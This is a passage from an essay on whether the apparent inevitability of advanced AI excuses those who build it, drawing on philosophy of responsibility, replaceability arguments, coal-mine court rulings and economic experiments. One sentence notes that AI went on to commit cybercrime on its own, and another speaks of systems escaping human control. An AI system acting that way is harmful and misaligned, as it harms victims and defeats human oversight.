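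Dafoe tells the story to show that costs eventually outweigh a society's preferences. The story also shows that people can redirect a system with a great deal of momentum. The local stations had the backing of owners, engineers and councils, but Britain still connected them to a grid. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a technology would cost $1 billion in its first year and $500 billion in its twentieth. A determinist would say that nobody could stop it in either year, whereas on Hughes's view people could stop it in both, although in the twentieth year they would need a very good reason and somebody willing to pay.

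Waiting therefore makes change harder, but acting early is difficult too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because nobody can yet tell what harm a new technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widely used and so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

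Dafoe runs into the same lack of information when he considers whether people could make the future safer by developing some technologies before others. In principle, someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. In practice, he says, a planner has to find two workable routes and predict where each would lead, including the later inventions that would follow from it.

To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended developing it in small steps, keeping designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and learning quickly from mistakes while they are still easy to correct. This is good advice for most technologies, but it works less well for advanced AI if the first serious mistake could be fatal, because then nobody could learn from it. On the other hand, people had more early information about AI than they had about the car. Vinge and others were warning about superintelligence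 decades before anyone could build it, even if nobody could prove them right. For AI, the difficulty may be that people had warnings early but won't have proof until much later, so they must decide how much proof to wait for.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers had a version of the inevitability argument called the idle argument, or lazy argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. According to the argument, if you are ill, fate has already settled whether you will recover. The outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless.

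Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this conclusion. He replied that fate can join events together. You may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, in which case it's false that you would have recovered without her. In another of his examples, if Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman.

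A developer makes the patient's mistake if she reasons that advanced AI is coming, so her work on it makes no difference. Unlike an eclipse, advanced AI will come only if people build it. Even if physics had fixed every event since the Big Bang, AI would still arrive through the work of people like her. Full determinism therefore doesn't show that somebody will build advanced AI *whatever she does*, which is the premise her argument needs.

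If someone else would build AI anyway, one developer's choice might make no difference, and Chrysippus has no answer to that. A patient who already had a second doctor with him could truthfully say that calling the first made no difference. So Chrysippus's reply refutes the appeal to fate but not the appeal to competitors. The reply works much better against the AI industry as a whole, because no second industry is waiting to take over.

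Unlike the patient, a developer who believes the prediction usually builds faster, to be first. *Why do we need social singularity?* compares expectations about AI to what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

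A customer who joined the run on the bank can't cite its collapse as proof that he had no part in it, and a developer can't cite the arrival of AI as proof that he had no part in that. The comparison is limited, because belief can't make an impossible machine work, and companies would want profitable AI products even if they had never heard that AGI was inevitable. Fisher and Severini don't measure how much of the race comes from the belief rather than from ordinary demand. Predictions can also defeat themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts that fear of advanced AI will produce political coalitions and demands that could change the technology's course before it arrives.

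### Different views of history

Fisher and Severini think the future of AI is not mainly a technical question, so technical experts may not be able to settle it. They compared the writings of "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, with those of "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagreed about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that there is no scientific proof for any of the answers, which depend heavily on how a person sees history.

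Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the record of human technology. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten out. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about when the flattening will come. The two curves look much the same until the S-curve bends, so more data from the past may not settle the dispute. Both kinds of curve have misled people. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a trend in coal use to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, but the American figure has since passed 90%.

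Fisher and Severini argue that asking experts doesn't avoid the problem if the experts got their view of history from people like Kurzweil. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

Their conclusion rests on a reading of prominent texts, not on a survey of why people hold their opinions. They also chose a very long-range question, where technical facts are bound to help less than they do over a few years. *On Inevitability* argues against inevitability but acknowledges that AI went in five years from barely writing a coherent sentence to committing cybercrime on its own. A sceptic who had ruled that out would have to reconsider. But even if the transformationalists were right about everything AI can do, that wouldn't show whether governments could have stopped its development.

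### How free choices can add up to near certainty

A determinist can reject fate and accept that people make choices. Every driver in a city decides freely when to leave for work, yet anyone can predict the morning traffic jam. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that AI offers such a large advantage that somebody will take it, and that it hardly matters who.

Suppose that twenty companies could build advanced AI, and that each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. So the probability that at least one builds it is nearly 99%, although each company was likely to refrain and nothing compelled any of them to build. If one company then commits never to build, the probability falls only from 98.8% to 98.6%. This is the best reply to the claim that AI can't be inevitable because humans are choosing it. It also fits Dafoe's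 warning to those who insist that AGI isn't foreordained. He told 80,000 Hours that reformers need to be realistic about where their efforts will have a lasting effect, because a competitive system may fully offset them.

The result depends on the companies deciding separately. If a single law covered all twenty and had an 80% chance of holding, the probability that somebody builds advanced AI would be 20% instead of nearly 99%. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises a similar objection to Barnett and colleagues, who he thinks ignore the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. He concedes that it isn't very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate collective action and thinks a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its technological path. The trend may well be too slow to matter for AI, but to show that, determinists would have to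 argue about treaties, inspections and what governments want.

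## Whether "someone else would build it" excuses the builder

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George in much the same position as an AI researcher who thinks she is replaceable. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has had to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells the story, an older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the work will go on without George, and that the next candidate would pursue it with far more zeal.

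Williams meant this as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one leaves people best off overall. If George accepts, his family has an income and the weapons research goes more slowly, so a utilitarian has to say he should take the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out Williams's two objections. The first is to negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which would make George responsible for the keener man's research if he refuses. The second concerns integrity. George has built his life partly around commitments like his opposition to this research, and Williams thought that nobody can really hold such a commitment while being ready to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful.

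Williams accepted that consequences sometimes decide what a person should do. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim can shoot one captive or else watch a soldier shoot all twenty. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, quotes Williams's admission that the utilitarian is "probably right in this case". Williams objected that utilitarianism makes a terrible choice look easy. Jim would certainly save nineteen people, who are begging him to shoot, whereas George would slow some research by an unknown amount and would have to keep doing that research for years. A developer who says that a worse company would take her place is comparing herself to Jim, but unless she knows a lot about that company, she is probably closer to George.

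Integrity gives a reason to refuse only to people who oppose the work. It applies to a researcher who fears a catastrophe but not to a colleague who has never worried about one. It would be strange if the colleague were freer to take the risk merely because he had thought about it less, so there must be another objection, one that concerns the people at risk rather than the builder's conscience.

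### The bandits and the beans

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (1975) treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that one person's act is too insignificant to matter. He observed that most people don't take the argument very seriously when they look at particular cases, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer.

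In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. Afterwards they feel guilty. When they return the next week, each plate holds a hundred baked beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013) because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

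Glover answered the bandit example with what he called the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit took a hundred beans in total, so he is responsible for one lunch, just as he was the first time. The principle applies where harm builds up gradually and each addition is too small to detect. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) distinguishes this threshold of detection from an absolute threshold, where nothing happens until enough people act. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who has already won has no effect.

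AI development could involve both divisible harms and absolute thresholds. Suppose a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year. Each has brought it forward by about nine hours, which nobody would notice, but under the principle of divisibility those nine hours still count. A catastrophe may have an absolute threshold, because a system either can escape human control or can't. In that case it makes more sense to ask how much each engineer changed the chance of crossing it.

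The bean example doesn't settle the case of someone who is replaceable, though. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting outside the village to step in for anyone who drops out, the villagers will lose their lunch even if one of the hundred stays at home. Divisibility is a reply to the claim that a bandit's share is too small to matter, but not to the claim that somebody else would have eaten it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) objects that Glover considered only the difference an act makes to others, whereas people who care about fairness think that treating someone unfairly is bad even if it doesn't leave that person worse off. On that view, the replaceable bandit still acts badly, because he eats food that belongs to somebody else.

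Glover also considered what would happen if people generally accepted that some wrongs make no difference. According to the 2021 notes, they would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour, and Glover suggested preventing this by keeping the idea secret from most people. AI companies can't follow that advice if they publish the excuse in essays that their competitors read.

### Harm that people do together

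Derek Parfit discussed a harder case in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we judge each shot only by the difference it made, neither shooter harmed him, which Parfit thought absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. On this view, the two factories that poison the same river at once would also be acting wrongly, although they would be excused under a strict test of individual control.

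Several companies are building advanced AI at the same time, so Parfit's principle applies fairly well to the industry. If two of them released systems that would each have caused a catastrophe, neither would be excused by what the other did. The principle is less helpful with an engineer whose rival is waiting for her job. The rival builds nothing unless she steps aside, so she alone has acted, and we can't tell from the principle how much it matters that he would have built the system in her place.

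Many consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, will also resist calling an act wrong when it makes nothing worse. Kagan (2011) describes the puzzle this creates for them, which is that the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. Some of these cases can be solved by counting the chance that one person's act tips the outcome. Suppose a government would order a pause if fifty leading researchers resigned. If a researcher thinks that the number of others who will resign is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, there is a 1 in 100 chance that her resignation would be the fiftieth. If the pause would cut the risk of human extinction by two percentage points, her resignation cuts it by 0.02 points on average, which prevents 1.6 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. This would be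 true even if her employer filled her job the same afternoon, because hiring a replacement doesn't undo her protest.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz held that a person can be accountable for a harm without making a difference to it. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew affected how badly the city burned. He argued that each airman was still accountable for the destruction because he had intentionally done his part in it. On this view, an engineer who joins an AI company, knows what it is trying to build and works on it is accountable for the result, even if the company could have quickly replaced her.

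Kutz's approach works better inside a company than between companies, because rivals compete and don't share a project. The airmen meant to destroy part of a city, whereas the engineer means to build something that she knows might cause a catastrophe she doesn't intend. So she has to answer for deciding to risk other people's lives, which may be easier to defend than the bombing but still needs a defence.

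### Replaceability in choosing a career

MacAskill used replaceability as a guide to doing good, arguing that the difference a worker makes is what she achieves minus what her replacement would have achieved. In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie's work saves only one extra life a week. She might do much more good by taking a high-paying job and giving away most of her pay, because whoever else got that job would probably keep the money.

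He extended this to careers that many people think are wrong. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she takes a job that somebody else would have done, so the company probably won't emit more carbon dioxide because of her. It might emit less, since she cares about the climate. Her donations help some people and her work leaves nobody worse off. MacAskill thinks that the world's poorest people, if they understood all this, would ask her to take the job. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, made them deliberately inefficient and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews.

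A developer who wants to use this argument has to meet its conditions. MacAskill didn't extend it to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, even though killers may be replaceable too. He was asking what an altruist has most reason to do. He warned against confusing people who take a controversial job to give the money away with those who take it for selfish reasons. If a worker would do as much harm as her replacement but to different people, he required the harm to be an unintended side effect and the benefit to be considerably larger. He also acknowledged that people in such jobs may burn out or pick up their colleagues' values.

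Schindler is an awkward model for a leading AI researcher, because he helped people by running his factories badly. Companies try to hire whoever will do a job best. MacAskill allows for this in charity work, where he expects Sophie's replacement to be slightly worse. The same reasoning counts against her in a harmful job. If a company hires Sophie to make its AI more capable because she is the most talented applicant, it will probably build the dangerous system sooner than it would have with the runner-up.

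Comparing the researcher with a single replacement is also too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the replacement leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on. If the researcher refuses a post and the company gives it to someone who was working on AI safety at a university, that safety work is lost unless the university finds someone just as good. If the replacement comes from a rival AI company, her refusal may slow the rival down.

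80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, later qualified its own advice. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) says that people would need a much more detailed analysis, like the one the charity had done for doctors, to be confident that being replaceable makes their impact small. It adds that someone who is a good fit for a job probably isn't especially replaceable. This weakens the excuse for a researcher on an enormous salary, since her employer presumably thinks she is hard to replace.

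Donations may not make up for the harm either, and after an AI catastrophe there might be nobody left to compensate. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, replying to MacAskill, notes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with everyone else in the industry. It quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought the people who packaged mortgages into securities had done more damage than they could undo by giving away everything they had ever earned.

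### "Better us than them" in numbers

People who argue that careful people should be the first to build advanced AI make a similar comparison. They go beyond the excuse that someone else would build it, because they claim that building it will reduce the risk, but their argument depends on several quantities that are easy to leave out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds advanced AI and 12% if its replacement does, but that the replacement would take four months longer. The difference of two percentage points in extinction risk favours building, since it amounts to 160 million expected deaths, but the delay would give researchers and governments time to prepare. If each month of delay removes half a percentage point of risk, abstaining gives 12 − (4 × 0.5) = 10%, the same risk as building.

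Small changes to the assumptions tip it one way or the other:

| Assumption | Risk if the company builds | Risk if it abstains | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| Abstaining delays AI by only one month | 10% | 11.5% | Build |
| Abstaining delays AI by eight months | 10% | 8% | Abstain |
| The company's entry makes rivals hurry, and AI arrives another two months sooner | 11% | 10% | Abstain |
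| The company is one point safer than its replacement, not two | 11% | 10% | Abstain |
| There is a one in ten chance that nobody replaces it | 10% | 9% | Abstain |

In most of these rows, building reduces the risk only if the company's safety advantage is larger than the risk added by the time it takes away. If each lost month adds half a percentage point of risk, a two-point advantage offsets four lost months. The company has to count both the months by which it beats its replacement and the months by which it speeds up everybody else. The last row assumes only a 90% chance that someone else would build if the company didn't. If nobody builds, there is no catastrophe, so the risk if the company abstains is 90% of 10%, or 9%.

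People can roughly estimate the delay by measuring how long rival developers take to match one another. It is much harder to say how much an extra month would reduce the risk. If Noah Smith is right that extra time would hardly help, abstaining leaves the risk at 12% and the careful company should build. Amodei has more faith in extra time, which weakens the case for his own company, because any time it takes away is then more valuable. He could reply that the replacement would be an authoritarian government, and that the risk would then be far higher than 12%. That may be true if a whole country stopped, but if one American company stopped, its most likely replacement would be another American company.

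The company's estimate of its own care deserves the most suspicion. If five companies each believe that they are the safest, at least four are wrong. A company can't easily correct for this by trying to be honest with itself, since its rivals may be equally honest and still believe that they are the safest. Psychologists can test in a laboratory whether people judge themselves more leniently when they think an outcome is unavoidable. Outsiders could also compare the companies' safety records, if the companies let them see enough.

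The calculation leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner, which some people think are decisive. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 20 million would die during a four-month delay. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay would result in two million more deaths. That is an enormous loss, but in expected deaths it equals only a 0.025 percentage point increase in the risk of a disaster that kills everybody. For the benefits to outweigh a difference of one or two percentage points, they would have to be much larger, or the disaster much smaller.

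### How courts have treated the excuse

Mining companies and governments have used the replacement claim to defend coal mines, and judges have had to decide how much evidence it needs. The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines, which produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau said refusing the leases wouldn't reduce carbon dioxide emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

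The Tenth Circuit rejected this "perfect substitution assumption" in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau had no evidence that other mines could easily supply the missing 230 million tons a year at a similar price, and had said that the replacement coal would cost more. When coal costs more, power companies burn less of it. A government forecast the Bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 and the country used 16% less. The court therefore called the assumption irrational as well as unsupported.

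Imperfect substitution can matter a great deal. Burning the coal from the two mines would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If other mines had replaced 90% of that coal and cleaner energy the rest, refusing the leases would have prevented about 38 million tons of emissions a year. But American law only required the Bureau to compare the options properly, and allowed it to choose the more harmful one for rational reasons that it disclosed. The judges ordered a new analysis without deciding that the leases were wrong, and left them in force. By then, companies were already mining three of the four areas.

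An Australian judge went further two years later, when Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7* explains that the court was deciding on the merits whether the mine should go ahead, not just reviewing the officials' decision. The company argued that if it couldn't mine the coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Chief Judge Brian Preston of the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) found that this was not certain. He said those countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines, and the company had brought no evidence about the prices and supplies on which substitution depends.

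Preston also argued on moral grounds that a mine's unacceptable effect on the environment doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical other mine might have the same effect. He was comparing a definite harm with an uncertain alternative, so this doesn't quite cover a case where the replacement is certain. He also found that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for this kind of coal. That is a good answer to the fear that mining would move to countries with lower standards, but it complicates his reasoning because it suggests that steelmakers might have burned a similar amount of coal anyway. He didn't need the climate argument to refuse the mine, because he thought its effects on the landscape and local people were reason enough.

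The company announced an appeal but later dropped it. A legal commentary, *Gloucester Resources case*, calls the excuse the "Drug Dealers Defence" and lists eight earlier Australian disputes in which courts or the government had accepted some version of it. After Preston's judgment, a planning commission in New South Wales refused a large new mine at Bylong and rejected the excuse on similar grounds.

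In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024), England's High Court considered a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven, whose owner said that every tonne it produced would displace coal from elsewhere. The judge found the minister's treatment of substitution inconsistent and irrational, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*. A summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *Following Finch Planning Permission for Coal Mine Quashed*, adds that the owner would have had to show near-perfect substitution.

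Australian law has since gone the other way in at least one case. The national environment minister decided that two mine expansions would not be a substantial cause of climate damage, partly because buyers would otherwise get their coal from another supplier, as HopgoodGanim's *"Living wonders" case fails as Federal Court dismisses climate change challenge* explains. Campaigners challenged the decision and lost, then lost their appeal in the Federal Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024). Their lawyers, Environmental Justice Australia, report that the appeal court found the law didn't require the minister to assess the climate harm from the expansions. A court can let a decision stand on that basis without agreeing that another mine would supply the coal.

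An AI developer could fairly object that AI differs from coal. Each extra tonne of coal does a little more damage, so removing one mine helps even if other mines replace most of its output. But a single AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a world with nine developers might be nearly as dangerous as one with ten. To that extent, partial replacement is a better excuse for her than for a mining company. The judges' demand for evidence still applies equally to AI, so she should be able to say who would replace her, how soon, and whether they would be more dangerous.

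### Permission, blame and justification

A replaceable developer might conclude that she is permitted to build, that she deserves less blame if things go wrong, or that she owes nobody a justification. The third is the conclusion of the inevitability argument, and it is the hardest to support.

For a consequentialist, replaceability can make building permissible, because if she abstains, the result is a world with somebody else's advanced AI rather than a world without any. If that world would be more dangerous than one with hers, she may even have a duty to build. But she must compare building with everything else she could do, not only with abstaining. If the risk is 10% whether or not a company builds, for example, the company might do better to campaign for a law that binds its rivals as well. She can't know that building is permissible until she has made this comparison, which is also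 what people are asking for when they ask her to justify the risk.

Many non-consequentialists think that each of us has a claim against others not to expose us to a serious chance of death without our consent, and that a rival's willingness to do the same doesn't cancel that claim. A burglar who takes a television from an unlocked house has to give it back even if two more burglars were coming up the road. But non-consequentialists can make an exception for cases like Jim's, where the people in danger would be better off if he acted and want him to. A developer who lowered everyone's risk could appeal to that exception. One who was no worse than her replacement would find it much harder, because she would be offering those people nothing in return for their consent. Both developers would also need some reason to think that those people would agree, as Jim had when he saw the captives begging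 him to act.

Replaceability can more plausibly reduce blame, but only indirectly. If George takes the job reluctantly, to feed his children and slow the research down, his reasons and circumstances make him less blameworthy than the keen chemist. Being just as easy to replace wouldn't reduce the chemist's blame. A founder who enters the race for money and an engineer who joins to make the system safer may also be equally replaceable but not equally to blame. Consequentialists, who often treat blame as a way of influencing behaviour, have a further reason to be strict. In a race, nearly everyone can point to a competitor, so if the excuse worked, blame would deter hardly anyone.

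Neither approach supports the claim that the developer owes no justification. Even if she asks only for less blame, she has to explain why she built the system. When she tells people that a rival would have built the same system, she is already offering a justification. They can reasonably ask her for evidence, because she knows far more than they do about how close that rival is and how careful it would be.

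## Experiments and surveys on how people act when an outcome seems unavoidable

Economists have tested the replacement excuse by offering people money to do something most of them think is wrong, and varying whether somebody else would do it if they refused. These experiments give an idea of how many people act on the excuse and what makes them more or less likely to, but they can't establish whether the excuse is a good one.

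### Mice and markets

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Bonn €10 if they let the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others took part in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20 and the mouse died if they agreed. In the market, 72.2% of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral standards.

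Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone in the original experiment had done so once, whereas the traders had bargained for ten rounds. They ran a similar experiment with students in Zurich, who could take money for themselves at the cost of a 60-franc donation, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. They first found almost the same gap as the original, with 41.2% taking the money when they decided alone once and 74.5% when they traded for ten rounds. When everybody decided only once, the figures were 41.2% outside the market and 41.8% in it. When everybody decided ten times, they were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. So repetition seems to have caused the original result, and the market seems to have had little effect.

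Some of the effect of repetition comes from how both teams classified people. They used the lowest price each person accepted in any round, so someone who played ten rounds had ten chances to be classed as selfish. Using each person's median price instead lowers the ten-round figures to about 57%, which is still well above 41%.

Neither experiment was a good test of the replacement excuse. When two people bargain over a mouse, either can save it by refusing, so neither can say it would have died regardless.

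### When one refusal may change nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, designed an experiment in which people could say that. They recruited 252 people, mostly students. About half decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. The others decided in groups of eight, all at the same moment, about eight mice. Anyone in a group who agreed to the killing got €10, and if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. (The mice came from laboratories that had no use for them and would otherwise have gassed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

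Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. All the mice in the groups died. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). It probably understates the effect, because a person in a group might be responsible for eight deaths rather than one.

The paper explains the choice with a short piece of algebra. Let *c* be how much the deaths would bother a participant, counted in units of €10, and let *p* be the chance, as he sees it, that the other seven will all refuse. If he takes the money, he gains 1 and loses *c*. If he refuses, he still loses *c* whenever somebody else agrees to the killing, which he expects with probability 1 − *p*. So he does better by taking the money when

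1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

A person who decides alone has *p* = 1, so he takes the money only if the death bothers him less than losing €10 would. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that the others will all refuse, he takes it even if the deaths bother him as much as losing €100. Taking the money can also spread through a group. A few people would take it in any case, which makes refusal look less useful to those who are slightly more reluctant. Once they take it too, refusal looks less useful to the next group.

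Falk and colleagues estimated from people's choices and beliefs that eight dead mice bothered the average participant about as much as losing €71. Yet €10 each was enough to get all the mice killed. They also estimated that only about 9% of people would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone. These figures depend on assumptions about how moral concern varies from person to person, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, but it is plausible that a group can produce a result most of its members strongly dislike.

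Some people didn't respond to the odds. Of those who were certain that their refusal would save nothing, 17.9% refused anyway, as Williams's chemist George did. Most of the rest behaved as the algebra predicts, taking the money more often when they thought they were less likely to be decisive.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that people first decide to take the money and then persuade themselves that the mice were doomed. In a second experiment, participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. The share who took the money was 39.7% among people deciding alone and 58.3% in groups. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 people with nothing at stake to guess how likely it was that a participant's choice would determine whether the group's donation was made.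 Their guesses were about the same as the participants' own, and both were far too high. If each of the other seven refuses the money with a probability of 41.7%, the actual rate, all seven refuse only about 0.2% of the time. People underestimated how easily one person can cancel the donation for everyone, so if anything, participants made too little use of the excuse that their own choice wouldn't matter.

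When the same groups played again after learning that somebody had destroyed the donation, the share of people who chose selfishly rose by another 12.5 percentage points. That share hardly changed among people who decided alone.

### Going first

AI companies can usually see what their rivals have done, so another version of the charity experiment is closer to their situation. In it, 240 people in 30 groups decided one after another, and each knew what the earlier ones had chosen. Overall, 72.1% took the money. About a third of people took the money when the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% of those who decided after somebody had destroyed it.

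The people who went first were in a similar position to a company deciding whether to hold back in the hope that others will follow. In the first round, 17 of the 30 held back, roughly the same proportion as among people who decided alone. On average, the first movers thought there was a 31% chance that everyone after them would also refuse the money. Only two of the 17 donations survived. In the second round, with the same people in the same order, the share of first movers who took the money rose from 43.3% to 76.7%.

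This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one company's good example will be enough. But the students couldn't talk to one another, sign an agreement or ask for a rule binding all eight of them, and companies can do all three. Companies also have shareholders, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so we can't infer how a company would behave from what a student does for €10.

### Whether disapproval stops people

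Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief. He added, in remarks that Falk and colleagues quote, "but that doesn't excuse it". If people can see so clearly that the excuse fails, perhaps a strong social norm would stop them from using it.

Bartling and Özdemir tested this in a series of experiments. Their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people didn't use the excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act, but did when there was no such norm. In the published version (2023), which has the same title, they are more cautious and say only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse. The caution seems right. Most people would presumably condemn taking money from children with cancer,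 but being in a group still made participants in Bonn more willing to do it.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found an even larger failure. Their participants traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade a single unit, and in another up to three. In a third, any one trader could serve the entire market, so anyone who dropped out could be fully replaced. In this third market, 83% of participants attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, against 16% in the single-unit market and 32% in the three-unit one. Yet people rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three, which suggests they still accepted the norm they were breaking.

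A few ruthless traders could have produced the high volume of trade, so the researchers also ran a market made up only of people with middling moral preferences and told them that the others were like them. This group traded just as much. In another version, the researchers showed traders selected results from earlier sessions, and those led to expect more trading by others traded more themselves. This is good evidence that believing they are replaceable causes people to trade more.

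Software is closer to the third market than to the other two, because a company can sell copies of one AI model to a rival's customers as fast as it can find the computing power. The norm against building risky AI is surely weaker than the norm against cancelling vaccines, at least inside the companies, where the work brings high pay and much admiration. So even if Bartling and Özdemir's first, bolder conclusion was correct, it gives little reason to expect AI developers to resist the excuse.

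### The effect of the words alone

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, changed only what people read about the situation, whereas all the experiments above changed the situation itself. They asked 2,414 Germans to choose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but emitted far less carbon dioxide. The choice could have real consequences, because the researchers picked a fifth of the participants and carried out one decision for each, either paying the participant the €25 or paying for a matching cut in emissions.

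Some participants also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. This raised the share who chose the flight by 5.5 percentage points. A similar sentence raised the share who chose an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, although that result is statistically weaker. For the choice between apples from Germany and from New Zealand, it had no clear effect. Another group read that their seat on the flight might stay empty, which appeals to a dislike of waste. This raised the share who chose the flight by 12.1 points, about twice as much as the sentence about someone else taking it.

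These results come from a preliminary draft. By chance, the people who read the replacement sentence were somewhat less likely to think that humans cause climate change. The researchers adjusted for this, but the effect was only five points, so a second study would help.

Participants also overestimated how selfish others would be. On average they guessed that 53% would choose the flight, when 35% did, and that 48% would choose the apples from New Zealand, when 25% did. Someone who makes this mistake will overestimate how quickly a less scrupulous person would take their place. The mistake made no practical difference in the Bonn groups, because one selfish person out of eight was enough to cause the outcome. It matters much more when a replacement needs rare skills and a lot of money.

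Holzmann (2026) made people feel replaceable as consumers and then had them vote on a carbon price, with three different plans for spending the revenue. Support fell by five points if the money went into the general state budget, but not under the other two plans. So feeling replaceable didn't turn people against regulation in general. It evidently didn't make them demand regulation either, though one might expect it to, since a law also binds whoever would replace them. The result may not carry over to limits on AI companies, which might not cost voters money the way carbon prices do. To find out, a researcher could give two groups of voters the same forecast of when advanced AI is likely to arrive, tell only one group that it is inevitable, and ask both about the same law.

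### Coming to like what is coming

Believing that something is unavoidable can also change how desirable it seems. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people, using different versions of the survey to make a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore seem more or less likely. Democrats and Republicans rated a victory as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even when the candidate was from the other party, but people without a party did not. In a second study, students reacted the same way to changes in their tuition fees, provided the change mattered to them.

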